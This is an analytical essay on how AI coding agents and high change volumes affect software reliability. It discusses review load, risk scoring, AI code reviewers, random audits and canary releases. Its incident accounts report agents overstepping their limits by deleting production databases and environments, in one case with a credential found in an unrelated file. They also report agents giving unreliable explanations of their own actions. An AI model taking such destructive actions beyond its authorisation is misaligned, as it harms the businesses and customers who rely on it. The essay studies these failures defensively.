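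Lemkin was an unhappy customer, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He also promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Why the agent deleted the data is much less certain. The widely repeated claim that it "panicked" at empty query results comes from the agent's own answers, and a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its action. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

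The second deletion happened at PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 24 April 2026.

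The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an API token, a key that lets a program issue commands, which it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. Railway required no confirmation. A single command took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

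The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, includes the same command and confirms that it took effect immediately, whereas a deletion through Railway's control panel could be undone for 48 hours. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

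This is the best documented of the four incidents because two companies with reasons to blame each other agree on the central facts. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because some details come from the chatbot itself. That caution applies mainly to the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, since the evidence for the deletion itself doesn't depend on the agent's account.

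### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

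An AWS spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters. But in a public reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

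These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The permissions made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro then decided to carry it out. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

Orosz (2026) argues in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that the engineer is responsible, just as a programmer who breaks a server can't blame the text editor. Orosz adds that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect until they have seen it happen. I think both points are right, but only the second helps in estimating risk, because a company that gives agents this kind of access needs to know how often one will delete something important, whoever is to blame.

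The evidence about Kiro's decision is thin. It comes from four unnamed people, and Amazon's public reply did not address whether Kiro had chosen to delete anything. AWS wrote an internal report on the incident but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", a narrower denial that does not rule out an internal failure.

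### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's online store had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the longest, which lasted nearly six hours, customers could not complete purchases or see prices and account details. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous "software code deployment".

The dispute began with a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also named new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, as a contributing factor. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025 and that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.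 The Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was embarrassing or because the company thought it was wrong, but there is no public evidence of which.

Amazon replied on 11 March with its second post in three weeks correcting the Financial Times, as Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* pointed out. Amazon described the incidents as "separate, unrelated operational issues". It said only one had involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and none had involved AI-written code. Amazon blamed that incident on a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. It also denied the newspaper's report that it had introduced new approval rules for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, but didn't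 specify which.

The briefing note and Amazon's denial could both be literally correct, because the note covered several months and the denial covered a few incidents in one week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". The engineer who followed the bad advice made an AI-assisted change even if no AI wrote any of it. By Amazon's account, the AI tool only gave advice and the engineer acted on it, so the relevant permissions were the engineer's. The process lacked a check of the advice against current documentation and a limit on how far one mistake could spread. Amazon hasn't said how much damage this incident caused by itself.

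Even if the four incidents were unrelated, as Amazon wrote, a growing number of changes could have caused them. But one bad week is weak evidence of that. Suppose the store normally had one incident of this severity a week. If incidents were independent, about 2% of weeks would have four or more, or roughly one week a year. If the normal rate had doubled to two a week, about one week in seven would. Amazon hasn't published the incident counts needed to tell which is the case. Job cuts are another possible explanation. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle, though Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages.

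Some databases of AI incidents omit these distinctions. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributed outages in both the store and AWS to inadequately reviewed AI code. The entry is dated the day before Amazon's reply. Anyone who uses such entries to count AI-caused outages will include disputed press reports as established cases.

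### Did many small changes cause any of them?

One test for accumulation is whether the incident would still have happened if the company had made no other recent changes.

| Incident | Who made the change | Kind of failure | Would it have happened without other recent changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent | Single destructive action | Yes |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Agent, reportedly | Single destructive action | Probably |
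| Amazon store, March 2026 (the incident involving AI) | Engineer, on an AI tool's advice | Faulty change that passed or avoided checks | Unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent | Single destructive action | Yes |

The three deletions depended on earlier decisions. At PocketOS, someone had stored a powerful token in a file, and Railway had put the backups next to the data. The agent's command triggered dangers that people had already created, and a company that used its agent once a year could have lost its data in the same way. Limits on what an agent can delete would have helped far more than limits on how many changes it makes.

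Two later cases follow the same pattern, though neither was an outage of a live service. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In October, an agent with access to a production company's server reportedly erased a finished television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

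The closest thing to a public postmortem about accumulation concerns a decline in quality rather than an outage. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code was giving worse results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes behind the complaints, each affecting different users at different times. One changed how much the model reasoned by default. Another, made on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026).

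The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic found that it hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes" and reversed it four days later. The checkout broke through the same kind of interaction between small changes. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect of all three changes "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Its staff had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation, and at first they did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in their tests.

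Even so, the first two changes each did harm without the others, so this was mostly a series of separate mistakes that happened to overlap. It also isn't clear that AI made them. Orosz estimated in March that Claude Code generated around 80% of Anthropic's code, so it may well have written the faulty code that cleared old reasoning. But a company-wide share is poor evidence about a particular edit, and deciding to make answers shorter is a different task from writing code.

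Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, counted seven organisations with major outages in five days in November 2026, including Microsoft, the bank Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which halted departures nationwide. Many people blamed AI, but Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported more ordinary explanations, and officials eventually blamed the FAA's failure on newly installed fibre-optic cable. Woodruff concluded that people had built and tested all the failed systems "the old way". That goes further than the evidence, since Microsoft's statement that agents weren't involved covered only its own outage.

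Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, suspect a slower build-up. They argue that companies have postponed repairs to old software, known as technical debt, while laying off people who understood it. In their view, AI contributes by encouraging companies to value speed and cut staff, even where no AI-written code fails. This plausibly explains why systems become fragile, but they don't trace any of the November outages to it.

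Blaming AI too readily can also hide the real fault, as Hall (2026) argues in *AI code quality* about the AWS outage of October 2025. The published cause of that outage was a defect in conventional automation.

A clearer case of accumulation may still be ahead. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, predicted one in August in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). On-call agents would try one repair after another, each making the problem worse, before any person got involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Abdelwahab has observed a milder version, in which an agent that makes a mistake keeps going and sometimes adds to the damage.

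### Why a build-up of changes would be hard to see

Investigators usually work backwards from the moment a service failed until they reach something they can undo. This works well for a deletion, where one command explains the outage. When several changes combined to cause the failure, undoing the latest may restore service, and the team then has little reason to look for the others.

If the extra failures come from changes that don't interact, investigators will correctly trace each one to a single faulty change, and someone who reads all the postmortems will find no case of accumulation. Only a count across many incidents could reveal it. In its briefing note, Amazon at least looked for a common factor across incidents, which makes the note more relevant to cumulative risk than a detailed postmortem of the six-hour outage would be. But the public knows about the internal note only because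 somebody leaked it.

Ordinary change histories often don't show which changes AI made, and surveys don't either. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company New Relic in which 78% of 200 engineering leaders reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code, but points out that the survey didn't match individual changes with their later failures. paddo also argues that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year. Searching only pull requests for AI involvement would miss changes made in those ways.

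Most incidents never become public in any detail. Stokel-Walker reports that the "four in five" figure came from Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, which surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. If 81% of them really had an AI-linked incident within six months, there were at least 243 incidents, but the public has detailed accounts of only a handful. In the same survey, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause, so AI-assisted investigations may also introduce errors.

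The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. Lemkin and Crane were customers who could describe their losses on social media without asking an employer, and a nine-second deletion is newsworthy. A slight decline in the reliability of a large company's service over six months is less likely to become public. Hanna and Muldowney add that companies have a reason to stay silent, because admitting that AI-written code had failed would weaken the case for their AI spending and layoffs.

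The lack of a published case is some evidence that accumulation isn't yet a common cause of serious outages, but a few dozen such outages could easily have happened already. Suppose that companies publish one in three postmortems of serious outages, that one in five of those records whether AI made the changes, and that one in four of those looks beyond the trigger. With these invented fractions, outsiders could recognise only one in 60 of the outages caused by accumulation. There would be a 71% chance that 20 such outages had produced no recognisable public case, and about a 3% chance that 200 had produced none.

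## How much can checking changes one at a time catch?

Most companies' main defence against a bad change is to have someone read it before release. The time this takes grows with the number of changes. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, a company that makes 100 changes a day needs 25 hours of reviewing a day, or five people reviewing for five hours each. At 1,000 changes a day, it needs 50 people.

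### Reviewers are falling behind

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that the average change that people released contained 106% more lines of code. Together, these figures suggest that each developer now produces about three times as much code for colleagues to check. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

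Faros AI, whose customers had the large rise in incidents, found similar queues. As teams adopted AI, the median wait for a first review grew by 157%, and the median time in review became more than five times as long. Each pull request also received 25% more comments, which suggests reviewers weren't just approving everything faster. But some of those comments may have come from AI tools, which tend to comment at length and were reviewing a quarter of the pull requests by then.

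The number of merged pull requests that neither a person nor an AI tool had reviewed rose by 31.3%. Developers were also merging 16.2% more pull requests, so the unreviewed share may have risen by only about 13%. Faros AI doesn't publish the starting level, and the same rise matters far more at a company that already skipped 40% of reviews than at one that skipped 2%.

Some of the faults that get through are easy to find. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, scanned 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that public projects had merged. The scan found 48 new bugs, and 23 of them were calls to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program when it reaches that line. An automatic check could have blocked these without using any reviewer's time. The study had no human-written fixes for comparison.

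### Boards that approve almost everything

As a second check, banks and insurers often have a change advisory board review major changes before release. The FCA found that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. The regulator suggested that many boards act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality.

Boards may have had little time to check each change. Firms in the review averaged roughly 50 major changes a week, so a single board that met for two hours a week would have had less than three minutes for each.

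A low rejection rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, however. People who expect hard questions may drop or repair a weak proposal before the meeting, so the board sees mostly good ones. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Meta which suggests that scrutiny can work this way. The trial covered 15,794 changes that a model had ranked among the riskiest 5%. For a random half, the researchers assigned an extra reviewer and warned developers who tried to release without resolving the risk. Developers in that half abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. The number of rejections did not change significantly, so counting rejections alone would have missed these effects.

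The trial measured risk scores, though, not incidents. A colleague who reads the code can also find more than a board that hears a summary of it. A firm could test its own board by counting the proposals that people withdraw or revise before the meeting. It could also compare incident rates for changes just above and just below the threshold for a major change. Even a board that only schedules changes has some value, because few other checks cover several changes together.

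### Sending only the riskiest changes to people

When people can't review every change, they can focus on those most likely to cause an incident. A company can train a risk-scoring model on its past changes and a record of which ones caused incidents. The model scores each new change, and people review only those with high scores.

Meta has published several papers on its Diff Risk Score ("diff" is the company's word for a proposed change). *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of the score on about 181,000 changes from the summer of 2023, 305 of which had caused severe incidents. The version then in use was a statistical formula based on about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents and how many changes the author had made before. The best version was a language model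 that read the code and had been trained on Meta's past changes.

| Share of changes held back for a closer look | Incidents among them, formula | Incidents among them, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of incidents, so both versions are much better than chance. But severe incidents were so rare that even among the 10% of changes the language model rated riskiest, only one in 140 was harmful. A reviewer who read 20 of these a day would see a harmful one about every seven working days, and nothing would distinguish it from the rest.

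Meta has since tried to direct reviewers to the right lines. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tested this on past outages in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*. They highlighted the two blocks of code in each change with the highest attention weights, numbers inside the model that roughly indicate which parts of the input it focused on. The highlighted blocks included lines that caused the outage 54% of the time, in a sample that may have been as small as 26 outages. When the highlights appeared in Meta's review tool, 48 of 55 responses from engineers were negative. Some complained that the tool had picked out test files and routine code.

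The score has been more useful for deciding which changes can go ahead. Meta (2025) reported that the score had replaced major code freezes. During one event in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on production. The company's models for configuration changes, another large source of incidents, were at an earlier stage.

By 2026 Meta was also using the score to release changes that no person had read. Adams and colleagues describe a system called RADAR, which had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. A change must first satisfy fixed rules, which exclude, for example, code subject to financial-reporting law. It then usually needs a low enough risk score and an AI reviewer's approval. Meta relaxed the score requirement from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, at least for automated sources with good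 records.

The changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Meta selected these changes for their low risk, so the lower rate doesn't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do. In the 2023 test, the safer half of changes already had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half, although both had gone through the usual checks. The fixed rules and the AI reviewer also select for low risk, which could account for much of the remaining difference. A footnote in the paper makes a better argument for RADAR. It suggests that experts examined every RADAR incident and thought a human reviewer would have missed the problem each time.

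Latent defects and conflicts between changes are harder to score. RADAR accepts some kinds of agent-written changes only if changes of that kind have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Microsoft's July update, which ran for months without trouble, would have met this standard. Adams and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several go out close together. If a RADAR change conflicts with another, engineers may blame the other one, and the risk model then learns from that error too.

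Developers can also meet a limit on each change's risk score without reducing the total risk. Liu and colleagues show that Meta's review tool advises developers to split up large, risky changes. This may turn one change above the threshold into five below it. Unless the five together are safer than the original, the company faces the same risk as before, but nobody reviews the work as closely as they would have reviewed the single change.

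### The harmful changes that still pass

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 50 are harmful, and people review the riskiest 1,000. Adams and colleagues say Meta's risk score is meant to place, for example, 60% of harmful changes in the riskiest 10%. If it did so here, reviewers would see 30 of the harmful changes, and the other 20 would be among the 9,000 that pass automatically.

The table compares this with ten times as many changes. In the middle column, the company also has ten times as much review capacity. In the last column, it still reviews only 1,000 changes, and the calculation assumes that the riskiest 1% of changes include a tenth of the harmful ones.

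| | 10,000 changes | 100,000 changes, ten times the review | 100,000 changes, the same review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that people review | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful changes in total | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful changes that people review | 30 | 300 | 50 |
| Harmful changes that pass automatically | 20 | 200 | 450 |
| Harmful changes released if reviewers notice half of those they see | 35 | 350 | 475 |

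Even with ten times the review capacity, 200 harmful changes pass without review. To keep that number at 20, the model would have to place 480 of the 500 harmful changes, or 96%, in its riskiest 10%. None of Meta's published results come close to that. The company could instead make each change a tenth as likely to be harmful, the same reduction it would need without risk scoring.

### What do AI reviewers catch?

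AI reviewers could remove the shortage of reading time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 public projects. Each pull request contained a bug that somebody later fixed. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes, so a company could have 1,000 changes a day reviewed for around $3,000.

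In half of these cases, people found the bug only after the change was merged. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of those. This is the more important result because it suggests that an AI reviewer can find many faults that human reviewers miss. However, performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the rest required checking other files, knowing the project or running the program, but Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

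Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the models found, but not how often they objected to good code. A reviewer that decides whether a change may go out has to catch bugs and also let good code through. In November, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested three Claude 5.5 models on both, each at three levels of effort, for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). The models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the results showed that 55 were wrong.

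More effort helped, but the models still accepted 45% of the wrong changes at the best setting and 78% at the worst. Some of these approvals were arguably reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

If an AI reviewer with these error rates checked the 9,000 changes that pass automatically in the worked example, it would catch about 11 of the 20 harmful ones and reject about 770 good ones. Having people check every rejection would nearly double the number of changes they have to read. The real result could well be worse, because harmful changes with low risk scores may be the ones that look most harmless.

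Other tests give much lower detection rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest systems detected about a third of known defects, and that Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The models, the bugs and the rules for counting a match differ between studies, so no single detection rate applies everywhere. A company would learn more by testing a reviewer on changes that caused its own past incidents.

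People and AI reviewers also find different problems. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the models were better at finding severe bugs. Pooling their findings raised the share of bugs caught to 82.1%. That figure assumes people would find the same bugs with an AI review in front of them. In a controlled experiment the paper cites, expert developers with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

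### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of harmful changes will get past both. If they miss exactly the same changes, 30% will get past both, and the second review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (March 2026) argues that an AI reviewer from the same model family as the AI that wrote the change is close to the second case, treating the two as samples from one source of errors. It also points out that a reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself.

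In the example of the instruction file with the wrong time zone, an AI reviewer that reads the same file will find that the code follows it. A separate requirement, such as "orders must show London time all year", would give the reviewer something else to check the code against.

Models can find some of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 pieces of provably insecure code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified the weakness in 70. They evidently had the information needed to avoid these faults but had not used it when writing the code. The researchers told the models what kind of problem to look for, which makes the task easier than an ordinary review.

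A model may gain less from reviewing its own work if it already checked the first draft thoroughly. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's Codex and found opposite results when each reviewed its own drafts. According to the paper, Claude had probably caught most of the errors it could find before submitting, while Codex had left more to find on review.

Using a different model for the second review seems to help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and prose written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so that model may have been a better reviewer. The records of the same-model reviews also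 lack the model's original output, and Song excluded one run of uncertain origin. A second supplier is worth having, but different companies' models often make the same errors, so it can't replace tests and written requirements.

### Auditing a random sample

A company cannot tell from a risk score or an AI reviewer how many harmful changes either has passed. It can estimate the number by having people audit a random sample of the automatically approved changes much more thoroughly than they would in an ordinary review. The sample has to be random because auditors who choose suspicious-looking changes will repeat the risk model's judgment.

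If a share q of the approved changes is harmful, the chance that n random samples contain none is about (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

An audit that finds no fault in 300 samples therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of harmful changes. Among 9,000 approved changes, that still allows up to about 90 harmful ones. The worked example has 20, and an audit of 300 would miss all of them about half the time. A manager could easily mistake the clean result for proof that automatic approval is safe.

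The auditors need about 3,000 clean samples to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, three times as many changes as people were originally reviewing. The required sample depends on the target rate and hardly at all on the total number of changes, but users are affected by the number of failures. If the company approves 90,000 changes automatically, a rate of 0.1% allows 90 harmful ones instead of nine, and limiting them to nine would take about 30,000 clean samples.

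These figures also hold only if auditors notice every fault. If they notice only half, 300 clean samples give an upper bound of about 2%. Latent defects make this worse, since an auditor who examines a change in its first week may be unable to see a problem that appears only under November's traffic. Rechecking some of the sample months later would help.

Despite these limits, a small audit can quickly detect a serious breakdown. If 5% of a new agent version's changes are harmful, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Audits also give the risk model examples it would otherwise lack, of faults that haven't yet caused an incident. At Meta, people review some changes after release, but RADAR exempts others from any human review. A random audit would be most useful for those exempt changes.

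### What a perfect reviewer would miss

A reviewer who knew the whole live system and never missed a fault in the change under review would have found the old query that broke Cloudflare's bot detector. The same reviewer would have rejected the second cut to the payment service's capacity, because the first was already live. Better review could prevent many of the failures that people now call unforeseeable.

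The same reviewer would still approve both changes that broke the checkout, because each was safe in the live system when the reviewer approved it. An approval can also go out of date when traffic grows or another team replaces a component.

A reviewer who sees one change at a time can't judge the total risk. At a company with 1,000 changes a day, reviewers make 30,000 separate decisions a month to accept a 0.1% risk of failure. Each decision may be sensible for the change in question, but together they lead to about 30 failures a month, a total that nobody decided to accept. Such a reviewer also can't know that 39 other services have the same time-zone mistake, or that a permission that looks harmless on its own completes a harmful plan spread across several earlier changes.

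Reviewers could read the waiting changes together, and a tool could pick out those that touch the same components. Without such a tool, a reviewer would need about two working weeks to check every possible pair among 100 waiting changes, at one minute per pair.

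## What can a gradual release detect when many changes overlap?

A company can release a change to a few users and measure the result instead of trying to predict it. This takes none of the reviewers' time and can reveal faults that nobody could have seen in the code. But it works less well when each change does only a little harm, or when a system has hundreds of changes rolling out at once.

### A canary, step by step

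Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a guide to running large services, treats a canary as an experiment with two groups:

1. The release system installs the new version on a small part of the service, the canary. The rest keeps the old version and serves as the control.
2. Both versions handle real requests at the same time. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is riskier, because a team that releases on a Monday may be comparing a working day with a weekend.
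3. Software compares the two groups on a few measures that matter to users, such as failed requests and response times. Google suggests a dozen at most.
4. If the canary is clearly worse, the software stops the release and rolls it back. Otherwise it enlarges the canary and repeats the comparison.

Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of requests go to the canary running that version, only 1% of all requests fail. An engineer watching the service as a whole might mistake that 1% for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for each version.

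Soak time is how long a change waits at one stage before it spreads further. Clare Liguori, an engineer at AWS, described Amazon's practice in a 2020 guide, *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*. According to Graphite, which makes code-review tools, the guide sets a soak time of one hour after the first small stage, 12 hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group. Amazon also requires a minimum number of requests, so an hour with little traffic doesn't count as a pass. The whole rollout takes four or five working days.

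A canary release can greatly limit the damage from a faulty change. The payments company Stripe moves a change from one machine to 0.5% of its traffic, then to 1%, 5%, 20% and so on, according to its annual letter (Stripe, 2024). In February 2024, a faulty change reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic and caused a six-minute incident. The three worst-affected customers lost 66 payments between them.

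Estimates of the overall benefit are rougher. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. The messaging company Slack cut hours of customer disruption by 90% from their peak after starting a programme to make deployment safer. That programme changed several things at once, so the reduction can't all be attributed to gradual release.

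Some companies now see canaries as a defence against bad AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they attributed to careful human inspection, but they wanted a lighter check in case it did.

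### How many requests does a canary need?

A gradual release can detect a version that fails one time in five after a few dozen requests. Smaller differences in failure rate take far more requests to detect, because either the old or the new version can produce a few errors by chance.

The number depends on how often engineers are willing to be wrong. The significance level is how often the comparison reports a difference when there is none, and the usual choice is 5%. The power is how often it notices a real difference of a given size, and the usual choice is 80%. With these settings, each group needs about

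n = 7.85 × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] / (e₂ − e₁)²

requests, where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the old and new versions. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 requests in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million, roughly 70 times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

The online shop takes 50 payments a second, so it can collect that many only slowly unless the canary is large:

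| Share of payments in the canary | Time to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | Time to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 hours | 38 days |
| 10% | 78 minutes | 4 days |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 18 hours |

These times assume a control group the same size as the canary. A much larger control group would cut them by a third to a half. But the canary needs more requests than the formula gives when errors come in clusters, which they often do. For example, one customer might retry the same broken payment ten times.

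Shops won't wait 38 days to release a new button colour, so in practice they have to accept that their canary releases will detect large faults quickly but miss small ones.

### Many small rises

Suppose the shop makes 100 releases that each add 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. The rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and failed payments go from about 4,300 a day to 47,500.

With 23,500 requests in each group, the canaries would flag a rise in only three or four of the 100 releases, and they would flag two or three by chance even if every release were harmless. Each canary compares the new release with the previous one, which already contains the harm from all the earlier releases, so each new version looks about as good as the one before.

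This is a calculation, not a recorded case. In practice, some releases would also reduce errors, and the error rate would rise over time only if the harm outweighed the improvements. But a company that tests each release only against its predecessor has no good way to tell whether the rate is rising.

One remedy is to keep an older version running and compare new releases with it as well. After ten releases the error rate would have doubled to 0.2%, and a comparison with 23,500 requests in each group would usually detect the increase. After all 100, fewer than 1,000 requests in each group would be enough. The comparison would show how much harm had built up, but not which releases had caused it.

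An old version kept running for comparison needs its own machines and has to keep working with a database whose format may have changed. It also lacks recent security fixes, and the customers on it go without new features. After a few months, the comparison may also be unfair. If the new version accepts a type of card that banks decline more often, its error rate will rise even though the software is working properly.

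If the changes are behind feature flags, the shop can instead run the current software everywhere and switch off the last month's changes for a random 1% of customers. This is cheaper and tests the combined effect of everything released that month. It doesn't work for a change to a shared database, because that change affects both groups.

A fixed target takes even less work. The shop could decide that no more than 0.15% of payments may fail, regardless of the previous release's failure rate. Google recommends using such targets alongside the comparison, because a canary and its control often share a database or network and can deteriorate together. A missed target alerts engineers to a problem but doesn't show whether it came from the release or the card companies.

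### A thousand changes in flight

A change is in flight when its rollout has begun but not finished. The average number in flight is the number of changes that start each day multiplied by the number of days each one takes. If a company starts 200 changes a day and each takes five days, as at Amazon, it has 1,000 in flight on average. Each change overlaps with about 2,000 others, because about 1,000 are already in flight when it starts and another 1,000 start before it finishes.

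Faster rollouts reduce the number of changes that overlap. The customer-service software company Intercom releases about 20 changes an hour, and a change takes 12 minutes on average to get from merging to customers, according to Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026). Only about four changes are therefore in progress at a time, but there is also little time to notice a fault before it reaches every customer.

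If all 1,000 changes go first to the same few machines and errors rise there, any one of the changes could be responsible. It is better to release each change to its own random selection of machines or users. The groups with and without a given change then have about the same mix of the other 999, so the effects of those other changes mostly cancel out when the two groups are compared.

Random selection doesn't help much in detecting conflicts between changes. If two changes each reach a random 1% of the shop's payments, only one payment in 10,000 is exposed to both. That is about 430 a day, so it would take nearly eight weeks to collect 23,500 such payments. Most conflicts would first become visible at the later stages of the release, when far more customers have both changes.

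Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to trace faults in its Azure cloud to the deployments that caused them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and that about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one in a day. When a type of fault becomes unusually common, Gandalf looks for a deployment that could explain it.

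It first uses timing. Each fault counts as a vote to blame every component deployed earlier on the same machine. The vote carries the most weight if the fault occurred within an hour of the deployment, and less if it occurred within a day or three days. Faults that appeared before a component was deployed weaken the case against it, since it can't have caused them.

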